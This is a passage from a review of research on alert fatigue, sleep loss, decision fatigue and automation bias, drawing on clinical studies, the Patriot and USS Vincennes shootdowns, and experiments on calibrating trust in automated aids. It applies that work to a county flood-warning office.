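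People's impressions of how often warnings are false do not consistently predict their behaviour either. Trainor and colleagues found no relation between the perceived false alarm ratio and protective action. Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who take shelter every time notice when nothing comes. By contrast, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region, found that people who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among those who felt positive about a false alarm. In the southeastern United States, people mainly reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not arrive.

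The evidence that false alarms make the public less responsive is suggestive but inconsistent. It should not replace evidence about professionals, whose situation differs in at least two ways. A controller can check an alert by glancing at a screen she is already watching, while a resident has to wake the children and leave the house. Responding is also part of the controller's job, whereas nobody will hold the resident to account for staying.

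The duty officer is trained and accountable, like the controller, but she gets four alerts a year, which is closer to the number a resident of Alabama gets.

### Clinicians who receive thousands of alerts

Hospital and clinic staff are the professionals most often said to suffer from alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that people use the term for two things. One is overload, when a person receives more alerts than she can sort through in the time she has. The other is desensitisation, when she responds less and less to the same alert as she gets used to it.

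They tested both using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received nearly 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one with five would accept about 10%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning they had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

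Ancker and colleagues counted repeated reminders towards overload rather than desensitisation, because a repeated reminder seldom contains anything new and still takes time to dismiss. To test for desensitisation, they tracked responses to six newly introduced reminders month by month. If novelty made people respond, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccination followed that pattern, perhaps because patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere.

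Six reminders are weak evidence against desensitisation, and these clinicians were already used to thousands of others. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to alerts did decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The alerts prompted doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors may have tired of them because they could ignore them without harming anyone.

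The overload result is weakened by comparing different clinicians rather than the same clinician in busier and quieter periods. A clinician with sicker patients gets more reminders and also has more urgent things to do than discuss a vaccine. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but not for time pressure or interruptions. They also could not tell which refusals were mistakes.

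When an organisation removes useless alerts, the override rate can fall even if staff respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug warnings, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If the pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. To find out whether the pharmacists had become more attentive, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

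Other hospital research reports worse results, but mostly less precisely. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients continuously, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff had disabled or avoided alarms because of earlier experience.

One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A manager who surveyed staff about alert fatigue might therefore find the least fatigue on the ward where the alerts had failed most completely.

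Four flood alerts a year won't overload anyone, but a storm might if the flood model, the road cameras and the fire-detection system all issue alerts in the same hour. A tool that repeats its alert at every forecast update would also produce repeats similar to those clinicians receive, such as 12 alerts for one flood with new information in perhaps two of them. The number of alerts dispatchers receive is closer to the number clinicians receive. In Copenhagen, about four in five of the dispatchers' alerts were wrong, but nobody has reported whether dispatchers there responded less over time.

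### When responding less is a mistake

People who ignore some alerts from an unreliable system may be responding about as often as the alerts are correct, rather than suffering from fatigue. Psychologists call this probability matching. If a quarter of alerts are correct, a person who does this responds to about a quarter of them. Ancker and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation of how people respond to alarms.

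Matching the share of alerts one responds to with the share that are correct is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that 25 of 100 alerts are correct, that each response causes a loss of 1 unit, and that each unprepared flood causes a loss of 10. An official who responds to every alert loses 100 units. If she responds to a random 25, she loses 25 units on the responses and catches about six of the floods. She loses about 188 more on the floods she misses, for a total of about 213. If she ignored every alert, she would lose 250. Matching helps only if she can pick out the alerts that are more likely to be correct.

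### Long watches

Operator fatigue begins sooner than most people expect. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They were rested and had nothing else to do, yet they missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Gouraud and colleagues' review of later work on automation cites evidence that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours at a time.

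A fall in detection can come from two different changes, and a standard measure of sensitivity separates them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve, and a higher d′ means that the person is better at telling a real signal from an ordinary reading. Suppose that in her first half hour, an officer watching river gauges reports 80% of real rises and wrongly reports 5% of ordinary readings, which gives a d′ of 2.5. Two hours later she reports only 60% of real rises. If she still wrongly reports 5% of ordinary readings, her d′ has dropped to 1.9 and she has become worse at telling the two apart. If she now wrongly reports only 1%, her d′ is 2.6. She can tell them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before she reports a rise, perhaps because so few apparent rises have turned out to be real.

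Only the first change is a loss of alertness; she learned the second from the gauges, much as people learn from false alarms, and a break might not undo it. A county that recorded only the rises she missed could not tell which change had happened.

Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. One explanation is that monitoring is hard work that wears people out, and many studies have found it stressful and demanding. The other is that monitoring is too dull to hold people's attention. Gouraud and colleagues think dullness plays a part, because people's minds wander more when a task is easy, familiar or long, and when signals are rare. In the studies they review, people spent between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something else.

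The two explanations imply different effects of automation. A tool that makes monitoring easier should help people last longer if monitoring exhausts them, but could make things worse if it bores them. In another theory, drifting attention is self-reinforcing. A person whose attention drifts builds a poorer picture of the situation, which holds her attention less well, so she drifts further.

Lapses of this kind are common in reports of trouble with automation. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Mosier's group examined incidents from a NASA database of aviation safety reports and judged that 77% of those with suspected over-reliance probably involved a failure of vigilance. This figure may partly reflect hindsight, because someone who knows that a pilot missed a warning will easily conclude that the pilot was not vigilant.

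### Automated aids after a night without sleep

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, found that tired people relied less on an automated aid and checked it more. Participants supervised a simulated technical system with an aid that helped them identify and manage faults. Each took part once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake.

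With the aid, participants kept up their main task well even when short of sleep, and the more highly automated of two aids helped them more. They also showed less complacency and less automation bias when tired than when rested. They seem to have known they were impaired and concentrated harder on what mattered most.

This had two drawbacks: their performance on a secondary task declined, and they were at greater risk of doing badly when the aid was no longer available and they had to manage faults by hand. The aid had therefore hidden some of the effect of sleep loss. This is a problem for a flood office, because the storm that keeps the duty officer awake all night is also the event most likely to cut the tool's power or data.

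The extra caution may not carry over to a real emergency either. Participants could neglect the secondary task without harming anyone, but the duty officer's secondary tasks are closing roads and answering calls for rescue. If she can't neglect those, she may well check the tool less carefully instead.

Staying awake for one night is different from sleeping too little for a week. People who have been awake for 20 hours generally know that they are tired. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed for 14 nights. The adults' lapses of attention kept increasing, but their ratings of their own sleepiness rose much less. If the participants in Reichenbach and her colleagues' experiment were careful because they felt tired, officials in the second week of a disaster might be just as impaired but take less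 care, though neither experiment tested this.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

Some researchers believe that making decisions tires people even when they have slept well. According to this theory, called decision fatigue, a person who has made many choices in a row begins to avoid effort and takes the safe or default option. If this is true, an official's use of automated advice could change over a single morning.

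Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Decisions and Time Since Rest Break*, studied 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. After each call the nurse decided what the caller should do next, and the researchers counted the decision as conservative if the nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day. The odds of a conservative decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, or about 20% with each hour. Over a typical stretch between breaks the odds rose by 49%, which would take a nurse from 50% conservative decisions to about 60%. Hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

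The pattern fits decision fatigue and suggests that a break restores people quickly. But the researchers observed ordinary work and did not assign breaks at random. A nurse due to stop in five minutes may refer a complicated caller to a doctor because she wants to finish on time, not because she is fatigued. The kinds of calls may also change over the day in step with the breaks.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the theory more strictly in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They also used nurses' decisions at a telephone triage service, where variations in the timing of shifts and quiet periods helped to separate fatigue from other influences. The study was a registered report. Reviewers approved the hypotheses and the analysis before the researchers ran the main tests, so the researchers could not later choose the analysis that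 gave the most interesting answer. They looked for a shift towards more urgent ratings and for a tendency to fall back on habitual judgements, and in both cases the data favoured no effect.

The later study deserves more weight because it was larger and followed a fixed plan, but it does not show that the Scottish result was due to chance. The two teams measured different decisions in different services, and a small effect could exist only where breaks are rare and calls are difficult.

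Neither team measured whether nurses followed automated advice, and the theory is vague about what a tired official would do with it. The easiest option is to sign if the flood tool drafts an evacuation order that needs only her signature, but to wait if she has to write the order herself and telephone six agencies. Decision fatigue would then lead equally tired staff with the same tool to over-rely on it in one county and ignore its alerts in the next.

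### Both kinds of fatigue in one emergency

None of the studies discussed here measured how officials' reliance on automated advice changes over a multi-day emergency or from one emergency to the next over a season. The Swedish dispatch trial covered nearly four years of ordinary work but did not record how tired the dispatchers were, and the sleep-loss experiment measured people's use of an aid on a single night.

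Fatigue from false alarms would be hard to separate from fatigue from long hours, even with good records, because the officer who has been on duty longest has also seen the most false alarms. If she followed nine in ten alerts on the first day of a flood and six in ten on the fourth, the log would not show which kind of fatigue caused the drop.

Shift changes can help separate the effects of lost sleep from those of false alarms. On the fourth day, a county could compare its tired officer with a colleague who worked the first two days, saw the same false alarms and then slept. If both follow six alerts in ten, lost sleep is probably not why they ignore the rest. Comparing the rested colleague with a third officer, who arrives rested from a neighbouring county and knows nothing of the earlier alerts, would show how much the false alarms mattered. That comparison belongs in an exercise, because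 leaving the false alarms out of the third officer's handover briefing would be irresponsible in a real flood.

One flood would produce only a few decisions from each officer, so counties would have to combine data from many floods to learn anything. They would also need to record when each officer came on duty, when she last slept, what the tool recommended and what she did.

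## Accident investigations and case reports

After a fatal accident, investigators can often recover what an automated system displayed, who spoke to whom and how many seconds people had to act. Few experiments or shift logs describe a single decision in such detail. Two well-documented cases come from air defence, where crews had minutes at most to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an enemy. In 2003 the crew of a US Patriot missile battery followed a computer's wrong classification and shot down a British jet. The crew of an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988, although their system was tracking it correctly.

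### A Tornado classified as a missile

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to shoot down ballistic missiles but could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

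The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar showed such a missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

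The crew had followed their rules of engagement. They didn't know that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Their battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

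The missing reply to the encrypted query was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the computer already counted it as a reason to classify an object as a missile. It was also poor evidence in itself. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the query system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises.

### A precaution that failed

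After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of the human side of the shootings, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready (*Patriot Wars*, Hawley, 2017).

Radar interference produced a false track, which the system identified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

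Over-reliance explains the Tornado accident better than the F/A-18 accident. In the F/A-18 case, the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. He had not decided to accept the computer's classification, so an experiment that only asked him to accept or reject a recommendation would have left out the cause of the accident.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the ban made the batteries almost unusable. Crews had trusted the computer's classification earlier in the same 30-day campaign. No more ballistic missiles came, so the ban was never tested against one.

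### How an army came to trust its system

Investigators can look back over years of training and staffing, which no single-session experiment can reproduce. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the Patriot shootings partly to the first Gulf War of 1991. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles strengthened a culture of reacting quickly and trusting it without question. Later tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not include this finding. According to Hawley, the Army also cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

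An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers in Patriot crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Skills may also decline after long use of an automated aid (deskilling), but the briefing attributed this loss to what the officers had practised, not to their use of automation.

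These accounts suggest that trust can build up in an organisation as well as in a person. Instructors could teach a new operator that the system was always right, even though the operator had never seen it succeed or fail. After one well-predicted flood, county staff could pass the same confidence on to the next duty officer, who would have no experience to support it.

Hawley's account is well informed but not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992 and the accidents appeared to prove him right. The full reports of the US boards of inquiry are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check the weight he gives to trust compared with faulty equipment or missing codes. He also acknowledges that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often they will make them.

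### A climbing airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the recorded data with the crew's testimony:

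| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Still only a civilian code; altitude about 6,200 feet | Reported a possible F-14 fighter and put that label on a large display |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
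| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Continued warnings; the captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 11,000 feet, then 12,000 | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | Nearly 13,000 feet at launch, 13,500 on impact | Fired two missiles |

The missiles killed all 290 people aboard. The captain had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

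The fighter report began with an automated reading. An operator had pointed a device at the airport to detect identification codes, and the device did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. It briefly showed a military code, perhaps from another aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. Once another operator had labelled the aircraft an F-14, the crew saw the wrong label on the same screen as accurate radar data.

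The large screens could not show altitude. Crew members had to read it from smaller displays on their consoles, and the captain was using his own screen to follow the gunboats. His main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but relied on colleagues who said the aircraft was descending. The adviser later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

The crew neglected good automated data because they believed one misleading code and then believed one another, not because they distrusted computers in general. A duty officer could likewise dismiss a correct river reading because two deputies on the radio say the water is rising, when one is only repeating what he heard from the other.

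A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. Fatigue and stress may have contributed. The investigators' report, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, also mentioned "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data". These explanations are plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and nobody could test them by rerunning the event with a rested crew or in calmer conditions.

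Experience may have given crews reason to expect an attack. In the month before, US ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. But at least 1,775 airliners passed through one nearby control centre's airspace in a week. Crews who judged by the aircraft they had challenged would have greatly underestimated how often an unidentified aircraft might be civilian.

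### What the investigators could not settle

Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error had changed the outcome. The head of US Central Command thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the report was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The captain had many other reasons to suspect an attack, including the unanswered warnings and intelligence about Iranian fighters. The chief investigator concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data.

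All three had the same evidence, but the question was what would have happened otherwise. An investigation of one accident, unlike a randomised experiment, has no comparison group to answer that.

Recorded data can correct what people remember. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or before launch, but the system recorded that altitude only after the missile had hit the aircraft. Some may have remembered a later reading as an earlier one. The first official account repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, officials first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor, but investigators found that it was climbing within the corridor.

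Even these recordings were incomplete, because investigators could not extract data from the display system that the captain and his closest advisers used. They therefore could not establish what those officers had called up on their screens. In the Tornado case, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty in obtaining American technical data in a compatible format among the reasons the inquiry took 12 months. A county investigating a failed flood alert could face the same problem if only the vendor can read the tool's logs.

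Hindsight also affects how investigators judge people. After an interceptor shot down the F/A-18 because of a false track, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer because he could have stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The board already knew which information mattered when it judged an officer who had seconds to find it. A crew that trusted the same display and hit a real missile would look well trained, so knowing the outcome can also make investigators too quick to blame blind trust.

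### An inaccurate storm graphic

Civil cases may leave much less evidence. Grist's account of the chatbot-made hurricane graphic of October 2026 came from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and had heard about it from a meteorologist. The county emergency manager wanted people to focus on the local risk, so he asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. He published the graphic, which was wrong.

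Myers said that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". He had requested a picture to support a message he already wanted to send, whereas the Patriot crew received an alarm they had not asked for. He may have checked whether the picture looked persuasive without checking whether the winds were right. That would be automation bias, but the account doesn't cover what he checked, how much time he had, whether he doubted the graphic or whether residents acted on it.

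In this case, an inaccurate graphic probably reached the public during a real emergency, but the evidence is a second-hand report about an unnamed county. The case cannot show how often managers publish such graphics or how many they reject.

### Why accidents cannot give rates

Hawley reports that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two accidents amount to one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board points out that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation would be even lower.

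None of these figures measures over-reliance, which would require knowing how often the computer wrongly classified something as a missile and what the crew did each time. The accidents would look the same whether the two fatal cases were the only false classifications and crews fired on both, or there were 200 and crews or commanders prevented a launch in 99% of them.

Disaster investigations leave out uneventful cases by design, as well as occasions when people trusted a system blindly and it happened to be right. If investigators find that nine in ten failed evacuations involved an officer who hadn't checked the gauges, they may conclude that failing to check is dangerous, even though officers may also have skipped the check in nine in ten successful evacuations.

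Lessons from military accidents need further adapting before they apply to a flood office. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide and feared for their own lives, while the duty officer has forty minutes. Her worst mistake may be to wait, rather than to act wrongly as the crew did. The cases are better evidence of how trust, poor displays and missing communications can combine than of how likely they are to do so in a county.

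### Learning from events that ended well

Investigators could learn more by asking the same questions about events in which nobody died. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner, and its crew also saw it climbing. The frigate's captain judged the airliner to be no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and emitted no radar signals typical of an attacking fighter. Two of his crew identified it as a civilian flight.

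The comparison shows that people could interpret the data correctly at the time. It does not show that the Sides had a better crew, because the airliner was not heading towards the Sides and the ship was not in the gun battle. The two crews' attitudes may also have differed beforehand. A case study from the U.S. Naval Institute describes an earlier encounter in which the previous captain of the Sides thought the Vincennes was too close to an Iranian frigate.

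On 8 June 1988 another US warship, the Halyburton, repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. An investigation then might have shown how easily a ship's crew could misdirect civilian traffic, almost four weeks before Flight 655 was shot down. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of other near misses in 1991, when Patriot crews nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

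A more systematic method is to investigate every bad outcome and a random sample of the others. Suppose 41 counties with similar flood tools receive 820 alerts in five years, and 20 end in disaster. Investigators examine all 20, plus 80 of the 800 that ended well:

| Did the officer check the gauges? | Disasters (all 20) | Other alerts (80 of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 20 |
| Yes | 5 | 60 |

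The sample included one in ten of the other alerts, so the 20 unchecked cases in it represent about 200 alerts and the 60 checked cases about 600. The estimated risk of disaster is therefore 15 in 215 (7%) when officers did not check and 5 in 605 (0.8%) when they did. The 20 disaster reports alone would show only that officers had not checked in three quarters of those cases.

Even then, the missing check might not be the cause. Officers may skip it on the busiest nights, when floods are also most dangerous, so investigators should compare nights of similar severity. They should also ask some reviewers to judge each decision from what the officer knew, before those reviewers learn how the night ended. For this, counties need to save the tool's display, the officer's messages and the times of both after every alert, including ordinary ones, because nobody can reconstruct these records months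 later if a reviewer samples that night.

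## Measures meant to keep reliance in line with reliability

Patriot missile crews did not learn in training that their system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Trainers can teach people about such faults by letting them practise with an aid that fails. Designers can change what an aid displays, and managers can change when officials see its advice. Experimenters have tested several of these measures, nearly always on volunteers and in sessions lasting a few hours at most. The routines an emergency office could most easily adopt, such as logging overrides, have had much less testing.

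### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it overlooked two faults out of ten during an hour of practice. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

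The first time the aid missed a fault in this test, 80% of the students who had only been warned about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during training. The groups were small, so these figures represent only about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. When the aid missed a second fault, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. A county would much prefer its officers to learn this in training, because people may drown in the first flood that a tool misses.

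The lesson did not extend to wrong diagnoses, however. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. A duty officer who practises only with false alerts may therefore learn to doubt alerts but still assume that no alert means no flood, so her exercises should also include floods that the tool misses.

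In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether seeing a similar aid fail early would make people less likely to follow its wrong advice later. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Whether students had received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

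The early failure also lowered trust. Among students who used the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail at the start never trusted it as much as the others did before the final error. They also checked more of the relevant readings (97% compared with 92%) but did not take significantly longer to decide.

Reichenbach and colleagues also questioned the eleven students who had followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not looked at all the readings they needed. Four had called up every reading but could not say afterwards what they showed. The last student could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway. A county that logged only whether its officers had opened the gauge page would count officers who behaved like the last five students as careful.

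The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Check the box!*, an article about AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which participants did better after researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Both can be true if training reduces the bias without removing it. But both spacecraft experiments tested students only on the day they encountered the failures. The duty officer may wait three months for her next alert, and the experiments don't show how much she would remember by then. Such training would take her about a day, and her county would need a copy of the tool that trainers can make fail on purpose.

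### Graded alerts, stated confidence and explanations

A plain flood alert looks the same whether the chance of a flood is 15% or 90%. A graded alert adds the likelihood, which can prevent needless responses. Suppose, as in the earlier cost-loss example, that acting costs 1, an unprepared flood costs 10, and a flood follows 20 of 100 alerts. Acting on every alert costs 100. Suppose also that the tool labels 30 alerts "likely" and 70 "possible", and that 17 of the 20 floods follow "likely" alerts. Only about 4% of the "possible" alerts precede a flood, which is below the 10% threshold for acting, so the officer need not act on them. Her total cost falls to 60, with 30 for acting on the "likely" alerts and 30 for the three floods she did not prepare for.

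A less informative grading would not let her ignore any alerts. If ten of the floods followed "possible" alerts, the chance of a flood after one of those would be 14%, and she should still act on all 100. She could then use the labels only to decide which alerts to check first.

Officials also have to treat the grades differently, and the Swedish dispatchers hardly distinguished between red and orange recommendations. They got no feedback on their choices, so an office that buys graded alerts should probably tell its staff how often each grade turned out to be right. The combination of graded alerts and feedback still needs a test in a working control room.

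Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, describe earlier results on displayed confidence as "mixed at best". One reason they give is that people misjudge their own ability. If a tool displays 70% confidence, the duty officer should generally defer to it when her own reading would be right less than 70% of the time, so she has to know how often she reads this kind of flood correctly. Henrique and Santos cite an experiment in which displayed confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but not their performance.

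Explanations have been more successful at reducing distrust than at reducing over-reliance. In their experiment on uncrewed vehicles, Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle. The more detailed one also showed which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed the score, so participants could see when the aid had left one out. With the detailed display, participants handled correct recommendations properly 94% of the time, compared with 88% with the simpler one, and took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 18. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that the detailed display saved time because it used symbols and charts, whereas the written explanations in earlier studies gave participants more to read.

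The detailed display did not, however, help participants with the 90% reliable aid reject its wrong recommendations. They rejected 65% with the detailed display and 67% with the simpler one. They failed to reject about a third even though the evidence of the error was on the screen. The participants were novices in a single 2.5-hour session, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would read such detail more or less closely after a year.

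### Deciding before seeing the advice

Forcing procedures make a person think before taking the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them online and analysed data from 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one procedure, participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the advice at once with an explanation, or had no AI.

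| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The procedures cut over-reliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%, but participants without any AI did far better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so participants must have lost about as many correct answers on questions with right advice as they gained on questions with wrong advice. Since a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, the averages imply that participants were correct on about 67% of the questions with right advice under a forcing procedure, compared with 72% when they saw the advice at once. Forcing seems to have made people more independent rather than better at telling good advice from bad.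 In a job where missing a flood is much worse than ordering a needless evacuation, rejecting more right advice could do harm, even if officials also reject more wrong advice.

The benefit also varied from person to person and, according to de Jong, was largest among people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a later experiment by de Jong's group, participants engaged with a forcing procedure when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. A new officer facing her first cloudburst might therefore benefit least from such a procedure.

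How much the delay matters depends on the emergency. Thirty seconds is about 1% of the duty officer's forty minutes, but in Copenhagen it would have used up the software's whole 22-second lead over the dispatchers. De Jong adds that workplaces that measure speed have little reason to keep such procedures, particularly if a rival product gives the same advice without the delay.

An alert may also be the officer's first sign that there is anything to decide, so her county could split the message in two. The tool would first ask her to look at the river by the mobile-home park, and would show its recommendation only after she had entered "evacuate" or "wait". This would not help on nights when the tool misses a flood and sends no message, so she would also need to check the gauges at fixed times. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether the procedure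 would keep working for years.

### Systems that estimate the user's trust

Some researchers want the software to detect when a person trusts it too much or too little, and to change what it shows her. Ma and colleagues' system estimates how likely the person is to be right. It infers simple rules from a sample of her decisions, lets her correct them, and applies them to similar cases with known answers. It then compares her estimated accuracy with the AI's confidence. The system can show her both figures, or it can encourage her to follow the AI when the AI is more likely to be right and make her think for herself when she is.

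In an experiment with 293 people who predicted strangers' incomes, this approach led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. The researchers could draw on a dataset of nearly 49,000 people whose incomes were known, while a county with 40 alerts in ten years has no comparable data.

Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the circumstances and learns from the resulting reward. It uses the facts of the case, the person's opinion and the AI's opinion to estimate the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust or not. On recorded decisions from three earlier datasets, its choices would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants did. None of those participants saw the marks, so the gain depends on people following them. In an office, the marks would be another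 automated recommendation that officials could follow too readily or ignore.

The prototype chatbot in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) ran with live users. It scores the user's trust between 0 and 1, based mostly on whether she accepts its answers, and scores its own trustworthiness from evidence that an observer enters. If the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a small margin (0.06 to 0.08), it warns her to verify the output.

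In one session, the researchers deliberately degraded an answer, which lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score to 0.492 while the participant's trust score stood at 0.876. After the participant read and rated the answer, their trust score fell to 0.650, narrowing the gap between the two scores from 0.384 to 0.158. Most warnings had no such visible effect. The user's trust score did not change in 21 of the 26 cases where the system detected over-trust and showed only the standard warning.

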